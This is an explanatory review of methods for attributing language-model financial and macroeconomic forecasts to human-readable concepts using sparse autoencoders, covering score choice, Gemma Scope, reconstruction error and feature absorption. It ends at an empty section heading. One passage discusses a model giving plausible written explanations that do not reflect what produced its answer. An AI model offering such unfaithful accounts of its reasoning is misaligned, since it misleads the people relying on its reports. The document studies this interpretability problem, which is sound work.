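# Attributing a language model's numerical forecasts to human-readable concepts, and testing whether the attribution is faithful

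## Forecasts, concepts and faithful attribution

Concept attribution explains a prediction by dividing it among ideas that people have names for. In finance, a large language model, which is a neural network that continues text, processes a news story and produces a forecast, for example that a share will rise, short-term interest rates will fall or consumption will grow more slowly. Researchers then measure what happened inside the network as it produced the forecast, and assign parts of the forecast to concepts such as sentiment, monetary policy or corporate debt.

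One practical reason to attribute forecasts to concepts is that a fund trading on a forecast would want to know whether the forecast depends on the news or on a quirk of wording. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) also give the economists' reasons, which are that language models are opaque and have biases that are hard to find from the outside.

### From text to a probability

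A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Expected Returns and Large Language Models* (Kelly, Xiu and Chen, 2024) illustrates this with the words "former greenskeeper, now about to become the Masters", where the next word is missing. "Champion" scores 0.95, and no other word in the toy vocabulary scores above 0.32. Unlike these scores, a real model's probabilities sum to one. To write a paragraph, the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation.

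A language model can make a forecast in a single step, by generating one character. In a later, revised version of the Brain Scan paper, the prompt contains a news article, the name of an economic quantity and an instruction to answer P for an increase, N for a decrease or U for uncertain. The probabilities the model assigns to these characters give more information than the character it prints. A model that assigns 0.70 to P and 0.10 to N favours an increase much more strongly than one that assigns 0.45 to P and 0.40 to N, though both would print P.

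Between the text and the probabilities lies a stack of layers, or blocks. At each token position the model holds a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each block takes the vector, computes an adjustment and adds it back:

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \text{Block}^{(l)}\big(r^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $r^{(l)}$ is the vector as it reaches layer $l$. The equation covers only one position, but in the full model a block also draws on earlier positions, so the word "fined" can affect the vector several words later. After the last block, an output step converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. Midway through the layers, the vector summarizes what the network has extracted from the text so far, and researchers look for concepts there.

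### Why a single coordinate means little

Usually, no single number in the vector stands for a concept such as inflation or lawsuits. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) attribute this to superposition, in which several independent concepts share the same space because the model stores far more information than it has neurons. A neuron in such a network is often "polysemantic", meaning that it responds to several things with no evident connection.

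Suppose a vector with two coordinates must represent three concepts, each with its own direction. Earnings is (1, 0), interest rates is (−0.5, 0.87) and litigation is (−0.5, −0.87). A first coordinate of −0.5 could mean interest rates or litigation, but the two coordinates together identify the concept, provided that the text concerns only one of the three. If all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the vector is zero. Superposition therefore works only when most texts involve few of the concepts that the model can represent.

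A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a few active features out of many thousands. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, presented the method as a scalable way to disentangle a model's features without labelled data.

A feature is a coordinate of the SAE's representation, and a concept is the name people give to it, which can be wrong. The position paper *Position* (2025) distinguishes the two. It identifies concepts by descriptions in ordinary language, and counts a feature as interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Many features with clear labels may not meet that standard.

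### Sentiment, technical analysis and the Sharpe ratio

Two of the concepts in this literature have meanings in finance that a newcomer could easily miss.

"Sentiment" can mean the tone of a text, favourable or unfavourable, or a state of the market. Tetlock's *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007) defines investor sentiment as the beliefs of "noise traders", whose views of future dividends are random, relative to the beliefs of rational traders. A newspaper column can be gloomy without investors being gloomier than the facts warrant, so a feature that responds to words of praise measures only the tone of the text.

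Technical analysis means forecasting a price from past prices and trading volume, without regard to the underlying business. A technical analyst would consider whether the shares had risen above their 200-day average, but not whether the company had raised its dividend. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave language models past returns and price charts, in effect setting them a technical task. The models extrapolated trends too far, although individual stock returns tend to reverse. A news article about chart patterns contains the vocabulary of technical analysis, and a feature may respond to that vocabulary without the model having analysed any prices.

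Researchers usually test a return forecast by simulating trades based on it. They rank firms by forecast, then form a long-short portfolio by buying shares of the firms at the top and selling short those at the bottom. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes money if the price has fallen. In one of their tests, Chen and colleagues buy the top 20% of firms each day and short the bottom 20%. When the whole market moves, gains on one side largely offset losses on the other, so the remaining return mostly reflects the ranking.

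The usual score for such a portfolio is the Sharpe ratio, its average return in excess of the risk-free rate divided by its volatility:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\text{average return} - \text{risk-free rate}}{\text{standard deviation of returns}}$$

Authors normally report the Sharpe ratio per year. A portfolio that earns 0.05% a day above the risk-free rate, with a daily standard deviation of 0.5%, has a daily ratio of 0.1. Multiplying by the square root of 252, roughly the number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of about 1.6.

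For scale, *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) reports 0.30 for the stock market as a whole and 0.51 for market forecasts based on ChatGPT's reading of the news. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* (Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.1 for a long-short portfolio built on the part of news that existing data could not predict, compared with 1.4 for the best of the well-known trading anomalies in its comparison. The portfolio's figure falls to 1.4 among larger stocks. These numbers are a good measure of how much information a forecast contains, but they are a poor guide to income because, according to the same paper, earlier studies of news found only a small profit left after trading costs.

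### From word lists to activations

Didisheim and colleagues recount that in 1933 the economist Alfred Cowles went through *Wall Street Journal* editorials by hand to predict the Dow Jones average. Tetlock later automated the reading with a program that counted the words in a daily *Journal* column from 1984 to 1999 and sorted them into 77 categories from a psychological dictionary. A statistical procedure then reduced the counts to the single combination that varied most. Tetlock called this combination pessimism because it gave weight to words of negative outlook, weakness, failure and falling. High pessimism predicted downward pressure on prices, followed by a recovery.

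Anyone could explain a score like that by looking up which words had raised it. The same was true of scores from the finance dictionary that Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published in 2011, which Kelly and colleagues describe as built by hand.

A 2022 working paper by Yifei Chen, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu replaced word counts with embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent text internally. They take the vector before the model produces any words and feed it into a statistical model of returns. According to *Discussion*, a commentary by Li (2024), the work covered 16 national stock markets and 13 languages. Embeddings predicted returns better than word-based methods, and larger language models did better than smaller ones. But an embedding is a list of unlabelled numbers, and Didisheim and colleagues call such vectors "uninterpretable to the human eye".

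Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, directly asked ChatGPT to act as a financial expert and judge whether a headline was good or bad for a company's share price. They scored YES (good news) as 1, UNKNOWN as 0 and NO (bad news) as −1, and compared the scores with the next day's returns. The sample held 67,586 headlines about 4,138 companies, all from after September 2021, when the model's training data ended. This guards against look-ahead bias, where a model appears skilled because its training data included the outcomes. The scores predicted returns, mostly those of small firms.

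Researchers began applying SAEs to finance in 2025. In May, Tatsat and Shater of Barclays presented what they believed was the first financial application of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings. The same month, *SAE-FiRE* (2025) used SAE features to predict earnings surprises, cases where a company's profits differ from what the market expected. The first Brain Scan paper followed in September.

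### Two forecasts, two explanations

Prompts and embeddings produce different forecasts, and the literature often runs their explanations together.

When a researcher shows a language model a news alert about a company and asks whether the shares will rise, the residual stream passes through the model's remaining blocks, which produce probabilities for P and N. Explaining that answer means finding which concepts raised or lowered the probability of P, without using the returns that followed the alert.

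Now suppose the researcher takes a vector from inside the language model, for the same alert, and feeds it to a logistic regression, a statistical model that weights its inputs to give a probability, here of a positive return. The regression learns its weights from years of past alerts and the returns around them, and never uses the language model's answer. Explaining the regression's forecast therefore means finding which concepts help to predict returns.

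The two explanations can differ a good deal. If alerts about small biotech firms tend to precede price falls, the regression will give biotech language a negative weight, whatever the language model would have answered. Or, if the market has already priced in good news, words of praise may strongly affect the model's answer but have almost no weight in the regression.

*Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (Lv, 2025) explains a fitted predictor. Lv turned 1.2 million analyst reports into embeddings, used them to fit forecasts of 12-month returns, and divided the result with a Shapley decomposition, a rule for sharing a total among its contributors. *SAE-FiRE* also explains fitted predictors, since its list of important features describes the classifiers that its researchers fitted.

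The Brain Scan paper is harder to place because it addresses both questions. Its September 2025 abstract refers to concepts that "guide" a language model's reasoning, but the importance figures in that version come from logistic regressions fitted to stock returns. These figures are evidence about which concepts in the model's activations carry information on returns, but they don't show whether the model would use those concepts in its own answers. The revised version explains the model's answers about the economy in one part and examines a regression that predicts returns in another.

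The concepts also changed between versions. In September 2025, Chen and colleagues used an algorithm to sort features into 17 groups, including sentiment and technical analysis, and measured each group's importance by refitting the predictor without it. The revised version uses 46 topics chosen in advance, which include neither sentiment nor technical analysis. It measures each topic's influence on the model's own answer using gradients, which show how sensitive that answer is to each feature.

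### Plausible and faithful

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it sounds sensible to someone who knows the subject. Chen and colleagues draw this distinction for a model's written accounts of its own reasoning, and point out that a plausible account can be inaccurate.

Lopez-Lira and Tang describe a headline that ChatGPT and a commercial sentiment tool read in opposite ways. The headline was "Rimini Street Fined $630,000 in Case Against Oracle". The sentiment tool scored it at −0.52, presumably because a fine sounds bad. When asked about Oracle's shares, ChatGPT answered YES, good news, and explained that the fine could raise confidence in Oracle's ability to protect its intellectual property. ChatGPT's reading is better, and few analysts would dispute its reason.

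But suppose the model answers YES to almost any headline that mentions Oracle. A researcher could check by reversing the outcome of the case, so that Oracle pays the fine. If the model still answered YES, now with an equally sensible explanation about the end of legal uncertainty, the researcher would have good reason to doubt that the court's decision had produced either answer. The original explanation would be just as plausible as before, but it would be unfaithful.

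Attributions computed from activations are closer to the model's computation than a written explanation is, but they can also be plausible without being faithful. An economist would find it plausible for "fixed income" to dominate a chart of the concepts behind a bond rate forecast. The chart would look just as convincing if the feature with that label responded to percentage signs. A claim of faithfulness also has to specify what the attribution is faithful to, because a ranking of concepts can describe a fitted regression perfectly and still misstate why the language model answered P.

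## Which number is being explained

An attribution divides a single number, the forecast score, among concepts. Several numbers from a language model's forecast could serve as that score, and a concept that looks important for one can look irrelevant for another, even with the same model and article.

### One answer against another

Suppose a model reads an article about business investment and gives probability 0.6 to P (increase), 0.2 to N (decrease) and 0.2 to U (uncertain). The log-odds of P against N are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

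$$s = \ln\frac{p_P}{p_N} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

A positive score means an increase is more likely than a decrease, a negative score means the reverse, and zero means the two are equally likely. In the November 2026 version of the Brain Scan paper, Chen and colleagues attribute this score to their 46 topics.

The advantage of log-odds comes from the way a model produces probabilities. Its output step first gives each token a logit, a raw score $z$ that can take any value, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

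$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{p_P}{p_N} = z_P - z_N$$

The log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their logits, because the sum over the vocabulary cancels. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that each component of the network contributes additively to the logits, if one ignores a rescaling step near the output. But the effect of a concept found in a middle layer passes through the nonlinear blocks above it, so dividing the log-odds among such concepts is usually an approximation.

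But U also cancels out of the log-odds. If the model gives a second article probabilities of 0.06 for P, 0.02 for N and 0.92 for U, it would print U, yet the log-odds would again be ln 3.

The score can also hide a concept's effect. Suppose that, in the first article, a feature for conflicting evidence adds 1 to the logit of U. P falls from 0.60 to 0.45, N falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and U doubles to 0.40. The score is still 1.10, so the attribution assigns the feature no effect despite the large change in the forecast. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns of this insensitivity and also notes that a difference can grow for two reasons. Here, the score may rise because P became more likely or because N became less likely, and an economist would want to know which.

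One remedy is to compare P with all other tokens combined, as *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama-2, does when it defines log-odds. The log-odds for the first article are then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The conflicting-evidence feature lowers this to −0.21, so it receives a large negative contribution.

### The probability itself

The probability of P is easier to read than its log-odds, and it takes U into account. But equal changes to the logit of P change the probability by unequal amounts. The table shows this by starting from the first article and adding 1 to the logit of P three times.

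| Pushes | P | N | U | Log-odds of P against N | Gain in P, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.10 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.10 | 5 |

If three concepts supplied one push each, they would deserve equal credit. Removing any one of them from the last row, with the other two left in place, would lower the forecast by 5 points. Those three effects sum to 15 points, although the concepts together added 37. In log-odds, the same procedure gives 1 for each concept and 3 in total, which matches their combined effect.

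The distortion is worst near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* gives the example of a prediction that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. The logit rises by 9.22, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point, so a concept responsible for the whole change would look negligible in probability terms.

The choice of score has changed results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts by copying activations from one run of the model into another and measuring the effect on the answer. A ratio measuring the importance of the last token of the sentence's subject was 4.33 when the researchers measured effects in probability and 1.22 when they used the difference in logits.

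Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, tested whether a model is right more often when its probabilities are more decisive. They asked GPT-4o to classify 100,000 news items as good or bad for a company's shares. The model was right about 64.7% of the time in the most decisive fifth of cases and about 51% in the least decisive fifth. They recommend a small set of fixed answers, because synonyms such as "rise" and "increase" would otherwise split the probability of one meaning. They also use only the ranking of the model's confidence, since language models often put too much probability on one answer. Attributing a forecast of 0.9 to concepts therefore explains why the model is confident, rather than why the event has a 90% chance.

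### Averages over number tokens

When the possible answers are numbers, a researcher can weight each number $v$ by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected value:

$$E = \sum_v v\,p_v$$

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) argues that the most likely answer is often the wrong one to report, and that the estimate should depend on how errors are measured. For squared error, it should be the probability-weighted average. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) applies this idea to a model that grades summaries on a five-letter scale. The model often gave one letter nearly 100% probability, so the method flattens the probabilities before averaging. *RELISH* (2026) describes a method that averages over only the whole numbers from 0 to 5 in one task, and reports good predictions from such small sets of candidate values.

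The three-letter forecast becomes an expected value if P counts as 1, U as 0 and N as −1, the scale that Lopez-Lira and Tang used for ChatGPT's printed answers. The first article scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The effect of a small push on any answer's logit is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_v} = p_v\,(v - E)$$

which comes to 0.36 for P, −0.28 for N and −0.08 for U. The corresponding effects on the log-odds are 1, −1 and 0. Under the expected value, a concept that makes the model less certain pulls a positive forecast towards zero and gets a negative contribution for doing so. The second article, with U at 0.92, scores only 0.04, and a push on P has an effect of about 0.06. It would therefore count for much less in an average over articles than it does under log-odds.

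An expected value of zero can mean either that the model puts all its probability on the answer that nothing can be concluded, or that it splits its probability equally between an increase and a decrease.

### Numbers written digit by digit

A forecast such as "consumption will grow by 1.23%" usually takes several tokens. In the example from *Decoding-based Regression* (2025), 1.23 consists of "1", a decimal point, "2" and "3". *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) puts the sign and the scale first, so that 72.5 becomes a plus sign, a minus sign and the digits 1, 7, 2 and 5, meaning +10⁻¹ × 725. The probability of the whole number is a product, which *Learning Optimal Transport Plans Via Autoregressive Token Regression* (2026) writes as

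$$p(t_1,\dots,t_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(t_k \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

where $x$ is the input and $t_k$ is the $k$-th token. Each factor needs another pass through the network, with the earlier digits now part of the text, so there are as many sets of activations to explain as there are tokens.

The logarithm of this product is a sum, so a researcher could attribute it term by term. The result would explain why the model wrote that exact string, but economists rarely want to know that. The strings 1.99 and 2.00 have no digit in common, yet they are almost the same forecast. Explaining why the model began with a 1 would also miss the hundredfold difference between 1.99 and 199. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) similarly observe in *Beyond Token-level Supervision* that training objectives applied to one token at a time often miss the overall size of the number.

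Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, offer a possible way around this. They gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and recorded its activations in the last eight layers before it had written any digit of the next number. They also sampled 100 continuations of each series from the model to learn what it tended to predict, and trained a probe, a small separate network, to recover the mean and median of those continuations from the activations alone. One part of the probe picks the order of magnitude and the other estimates the value at that scale.

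The probe identified the order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. For series between −1 and 1, its mean squared error in recovering the model's median was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for using the average of the series. A second probe estimated the spread of the model's predictions, and its 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's samples. When the researchers trained this second probe on artificial series and tested it on real ones, its 90% intervals contained only 67.7% of the samples.

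Such a probe computes a single number from activations, so a researcher could in principle divide that number among features. But the probe is a separate model fitted to the language model's activations, and it might rely on information in them that the language model does not use when it writes the digits. Neither Piskorz and colleagues nor the papers above on expected values and digit strings attribute their predictions to named concepts.

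### The output of a fitted predictor

Named concepts appear more often in explanations of fitted predictors. The logistic regression in the November 2026 Brain Scan also produces log-odds, in this case of a positive share return:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $\beta_j$ is its learned regression weight, and $b$ is a constant. Each feature contributes exactly $\beta_j a_j$, with no further layers to approximate.

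The regression learns to predict the sign of the return over three days, from the day before a news alert to the day after, but the portfolio earns the return of the next trading session, from open to close. An attribution of the regression's output therefore explains a forecast of something slightly different from what the portfolio earns.

The refitting exercise in the February 2026 version explains yet another number, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio. Because that ratio summarizes several years of trades, the exercise can show that sentiment features helped the strategy over that period, but not why the regression ranked one company above another on a particular morning.

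### Fourteen forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*

The macroeconomic part of the November 2026 Brain Scan follows a design from 2023. Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, wanted a substitute for surveys of what people expect from the economy. Bybee drew 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles at random from each month between 1984 and 2021 and gave the headlines to GPT-3.5. For each of fourteen quantities, the model had to answer whether the news would increase it or decrease it, or that it was uncertain. Bybee then combined the answers into a balance statistic:

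$$\text{balance} = \frac{\text{increases} - \text{decreases}}{\text{increases} + \text{decreases}}$$

"Uncertain" replies are also excluded here. They were the majority for every quantity, ranging from 58% of replies for the S&P 500 share index to 92% for housing starts. That leaves about 25 articles a month to determine the housing starts forecast.

Chen and colleagues use Gemma-2-9B-IT, a fairly small open model whose activations they can record. They give it *Journal* news from 2000 to 2021, and it answers P, U or N for fourteen variables, including consumer prices, employment, real consumption, several kinds of investment and two interest rates. They average the answers over time and compare thirteen of the resulting series with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs quarterly. They compare the S&P 500 series with a survey of individual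 investors.

The agreement varies widely. The table gives three of the correlations, alongside Bybee's for GPT-3.5. A level is the professionals' forecast itself, such as a Treasury bill rate of 5%, and a revision is the change from their previous forecast.

| Variable | Gemma, levels | GPT-3.5, levels | GPT-3.5, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real nonresidential investment | 0.590 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
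| AAA corporate bond rate | 0.088 | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | −0.399 | −0.37 | 0.34 |

The correlation of −0.399 with the level is weak evidence that Gemma misread the news. Gemma was asked for a direction, and news of coming rate cuts is likely to appear when rates are high, so a competent reader could easily produce a negative correlation with the level. GPT-3.5's answers also had a negative correlation with the level, but they agreed moderately with the professionals' forecast revisions, which Bybee expected to be the closer match for recent news. The stronger evidence against Gemma comes from the 2008 financial crisis, when its answers pointed to a sharp rise in the bill rate while the professionals were revising their forecasts down.

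### Explaining a forecast that misses the survey

A poor forecast can still have a correct explanation. The Treasury bill forecast is a good one to attribute if the aim is to find out why Gemma went wrong in 2008. Chen and colleagues later correct that forecast by strengthening a feature linked to central bank bond-buying.

The attribution is much less useful to someone who wants to learn what moves human expectations. A correlation of 0.590 means the model's series and the survey share about 35% of their variation, and at 0.088 they share less than 1%. Readers can therefore learn about Gemma from a chart of the concepts behind its AAA bond forecast, but next to nothing about bond analysts. Even for nonresidential investment, the model and the professionals could reach similar forecasts for different reasons. For example, the professionals might watch credit conditions while the model responds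 to the general tone of business news.

Chen and colleagues also validate a different number from the one they explain. They correlate averaged answers with the survey, but the scores they attribute to concepts are log-odds. Articles with log-odds of 0.1 and 5 can both produce a P and then count equally in the average answer, but the second has a score fifty times as large to divide among concepts. An article that produces a U adds no direction to the average, but its log-odds may still be far from zero. If Gemma answers U nearly as often as GPT-3.5 did, much of the attribution could come from articles for which the model gave no direction. Correlating the average log-odds with the survey would be a more direct test, because it would validate the number that the attribution explains.

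## Finding concepts inside the network with sparse autoencoders

Researchers attribute a forecast score to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than to single coordinates of the residual stream, because each coordinate mixes many concepts.

### Taking a vector apart

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a residual-stream vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$, written $\hat{x}$. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two steps as

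$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant, which gives every feature a raw value. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of these values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder direction, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results.

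Suppose the residual stream has only three coordinates, the vector is (2.6, 1.8, 0.5), and the SAE has four features. To keep the arithmetic short, the constants are zero and the encoder uses each feature's decoder direction as its weights. (Real SAEs learn the two separately.)

| Feature | Decoder direction | Raw value | After ReLU | After JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
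| Earnings | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Litigation | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mergers | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.68 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU, the simplest activation function, replaces negative values with zero. JumpReLU also sets any value below a threshold to zero. The SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, but here they are all 0.7. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values, so with $K = 2$ it would give the same result as JumpReLU in this case. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU can keep a different number of features for each token.

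With the JumpReLU activations, the vector becomes

$$(2.6,\ 1.8,\ 0.5) = 3.0\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1.0\,(0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0) + (0,\ 0,\ 0.5)$$

The first two terms are the active features. The last term is the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reproduce.

### What training penalises

An SAE learns its weights by minimising a loss over a large number of recorded vectors. In Gemma Scope the loss is

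$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active features, and the constant $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active feature. In the example, the two-feature version has a loss of $0.25 + 2\lambda$. Activating the litigation feature would remove the error but add another $\lambda$, so leaving it out gives a lower loss whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25. The reconstruction error can therefore contain a real concept that was only weakly present in the text.

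Early SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead of their number, which also made active features look weaker than they were. At $\lambda = 0.3$, this penalty would lower the best activation for interest rates from 3.0 to 2.85. JumpReLU and TopK largely separate choosing which features are active from estimating their strength. Lieberum and colleagues report that human raters found features from the two methods about equally interpretable.

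With TopK, a feature outside the top $K$ receives no training signal, and one that stays outside for long enough is considered "dead". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to compute a second reconstruction from the dead features alone and periodically add its error to the loss.

### The SAE in the finance work

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues use a ready-made SAE from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. The SAE takes the 3,584-coordinate vectors in the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B-IT at layer 20 and rewrites each one using 131,072 features, or about 37 per coordinate. Its file name suggests that about 81 features are active at a typical token, or roughly one in 1,600.

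Using a ready-made SAE saves computing power and storage. The main Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 SAEs, and producing it took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The recorded vectors for a single layer took up about 100 tebibytes of disk. The drawback is that DeepMind trained the SAE on general text with chat formatting added, so its features cover cooking and sport as well as finance.

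According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) applied one of these SAEs, with about 16,000 features, to the largest model as it graded summaries. On average, 43 to 46 features were active per prompt, fewer than the SAE's nominal 60. Only 132 to 152 different features were active across all 1,600 summaries, and 13 or 14 of them were active for at least 99% of the summaries.

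Features that are active on nearly every prompt probably reflect the unchanging instructions more than the summary. Forecasting studies also use the same prompt for thousands of articles, so a feature can be strongly active in all of them without responding to any of the news.

### One layer out of 42

Lieberum and colleagues number the layers from zero, so "layer 20" means the residual stream vector after the 21st of Gemma's 42 blocks. The later blocks receive all their information about the text from the vectors at this layer, across all token positions.

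A concept may still be missing at layer 20 because the network has not yet formed it. For the headline about Rimini Street's fine in its case against Oracle, the vectors at layer 20 might represent a fine, a lawsuit and two company names, which a later block combines into good news for Oracle. An attribution at layer 20 would then credit the fine and the lawsuit but omit the good news for Oracle, which determined the forecast.

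Comparing several layers would help reveal such cases. For the instruction-tuned model that Chen and colleagues use, Gemma Scope includes SAEs only at layers 9, 20 and 31. It also includes SAEs for every layer of the base model, the version before instruction tuning. Lieberum and colleagues found that these also work on the instruction-tuned model, disturbing its predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on it directly.

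### The error that no concept explains

Researchers measure reconstruction error in two ways. They compute the fraction of the variation in the vectors that the SAE fails to reproduce. They also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

The reconstruction error can be a small part of the vector but a large part of the forecast. In the worked example, the error makes up about 2% of the vector's squared length. If the rest of the network multiplies the three coordinates by 0.1, 0.1 and 2 and adds the results to give the forecast score, the score is 1.44. Interest rates contribute 0.42 of this, earnings 0.02 and the reconstruction error 1.00, or 69%.

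Attributions in finance use the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs harm the model's predictions more than SAEs trained on the outputs of individual components, even though both leave a similar fraction of the variation unexplained. They suggest this is because the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers pass on, while a single component adds only a small part of it.

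The harm also varies with the text. It was lowest for a set of mathematics problems and highest for the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the SAEs had seen mostly English. In the residual stream, reconstruction error is close to zero over the first few tokens, then rises and gradually levels off. A forecast comes at the end of the prompt, where the error is larger than at the start. An SAE used on financial news therefore needs its error measured on that news, at the position where the model answers.

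Chen and colleagues keep the reconstruction error from changing the forecasts they explain. They calculate the effects of features at the model's original vector, and they steer the model by adding to that vector instead of replacing it with the reconstruction. But their charts divide all of the measured contribution among five themes, which cover 7,278 features. The charts leave out the reconstruction error and the other 123,794 features, so they would look the same even if these supplied most of a forecast.

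### Splitting and absorption

A wider SAE, which has more features, reconstructs vectors more accurately at the same level of sparsity. However, the extra features may divide up concepts that a narrower SAE already represents instead of representing new ones. This is called feature splitting. For example, a single "bonds" feature in a narrow SAE might become separate features for Treasury auctions, corporate debt and municipal defaults in a wider one.

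Splitting can distort a ranking of individual features. A concept such as bonds may rank first if it contributes 0.9 to a forecast through one feature, but if that contribution is split across three features at 0.3 each, it may rank below a concept with a single feature at 0.4. Adding up the contributions of a concept's features solves this if the researcher has found all of them.

Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when a general feature stays inactive in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature represents the general concept there. Suppose an SAE has one feature for central banks and another for the Federal Reserve. If both are active for a story about the Federal Reserve, the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. If the Federal Reserve feature's decoder direction includes the central-bank direction, that feature can reconstruct the vector by itself, with a penalty of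 $\lambda$.

The central-bank feature would then be active for stories about the European Central Bank or the Bank of Japan, but not for stories about the Federal Reserve. A researcher who tested it on European news would find no errors. Yet an attribution of American interest rate forecasts would assign the feature no influence, even though the model was representing a central bank.

Both problems follow from the sparsity penalty, which rewards short descriptions whether or not they match how an economist would divide up the subject. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the penalty leads wide SAEs to learn frequent combinations of existing features. They also note that narrower SAEs miss some features entirely, and list measuring how much they miss as an open problem.

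### Concepts without a direction of their own

An SAE represents a concept as a direction, and a larger activation means more of the concept. Some concepts don't have this form. Months of the year, for example, fit more naturally on a circle, since January follows December.

Suppose a model places the months 30 degrees apart on a circle, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1). February is then at (0.87, 0.5). An SAE with features for January and April would represent February as 0.87 of January plus 0.5 of April, and an attribution would credit April for a forecast about February. A separate feature for each month would avoid this but would not represent the order of the months. Lieberum and colleagues list circular features among the problems that SAEs do not yet handle efficiently, along with features that may not be linear in any sense.

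A concept can also lack a feature even when some features seem to track it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) searched for reasoning features in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. It selected the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning texts from other texts, then removed those that individual words could easily trigger. It used a language model to help look for counterexamples to 40 of the remaining features, and none of the 40 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Economic concepts such as risk aversion are also abstract, so a feature active in texts about risk-averse investors may be responding to something else those texts share.

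### Directions from labelled examples

Researchers who already know which concept they want can look for it directly, with a probe. To find monetary policy, they would collect some articles about it and some about other subjects, record the residual-stream vectors, and fit a classifier:

$$p(\text{monetary policy} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The learned vector $w$ is the direction that best separates the two sets of articles. A probe takes far less compute to train than an SAE, and its concept is named from the start. However, every concept needs its own labelled examples, and probes cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

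Like the probes for numerical forecasts, a concept probe may rely on information that the language model never uses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which probes reached high accuracy even on randomised embeddings. SAE features have a similar weakness, since an SAE learns to reconstruct the vector rather than to predict the model's answer.

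Probes are also less suited to dividing a forecast among concepts, because their contributions need not add up to the whole. Stories about inflation are often also about interest rates, so separate probes for the two may respond to the same part of the vector and both miss another part. By contrast, an SAE's active features, constant term and reconstruction error always add up to the original vector.

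### Concept component analysis

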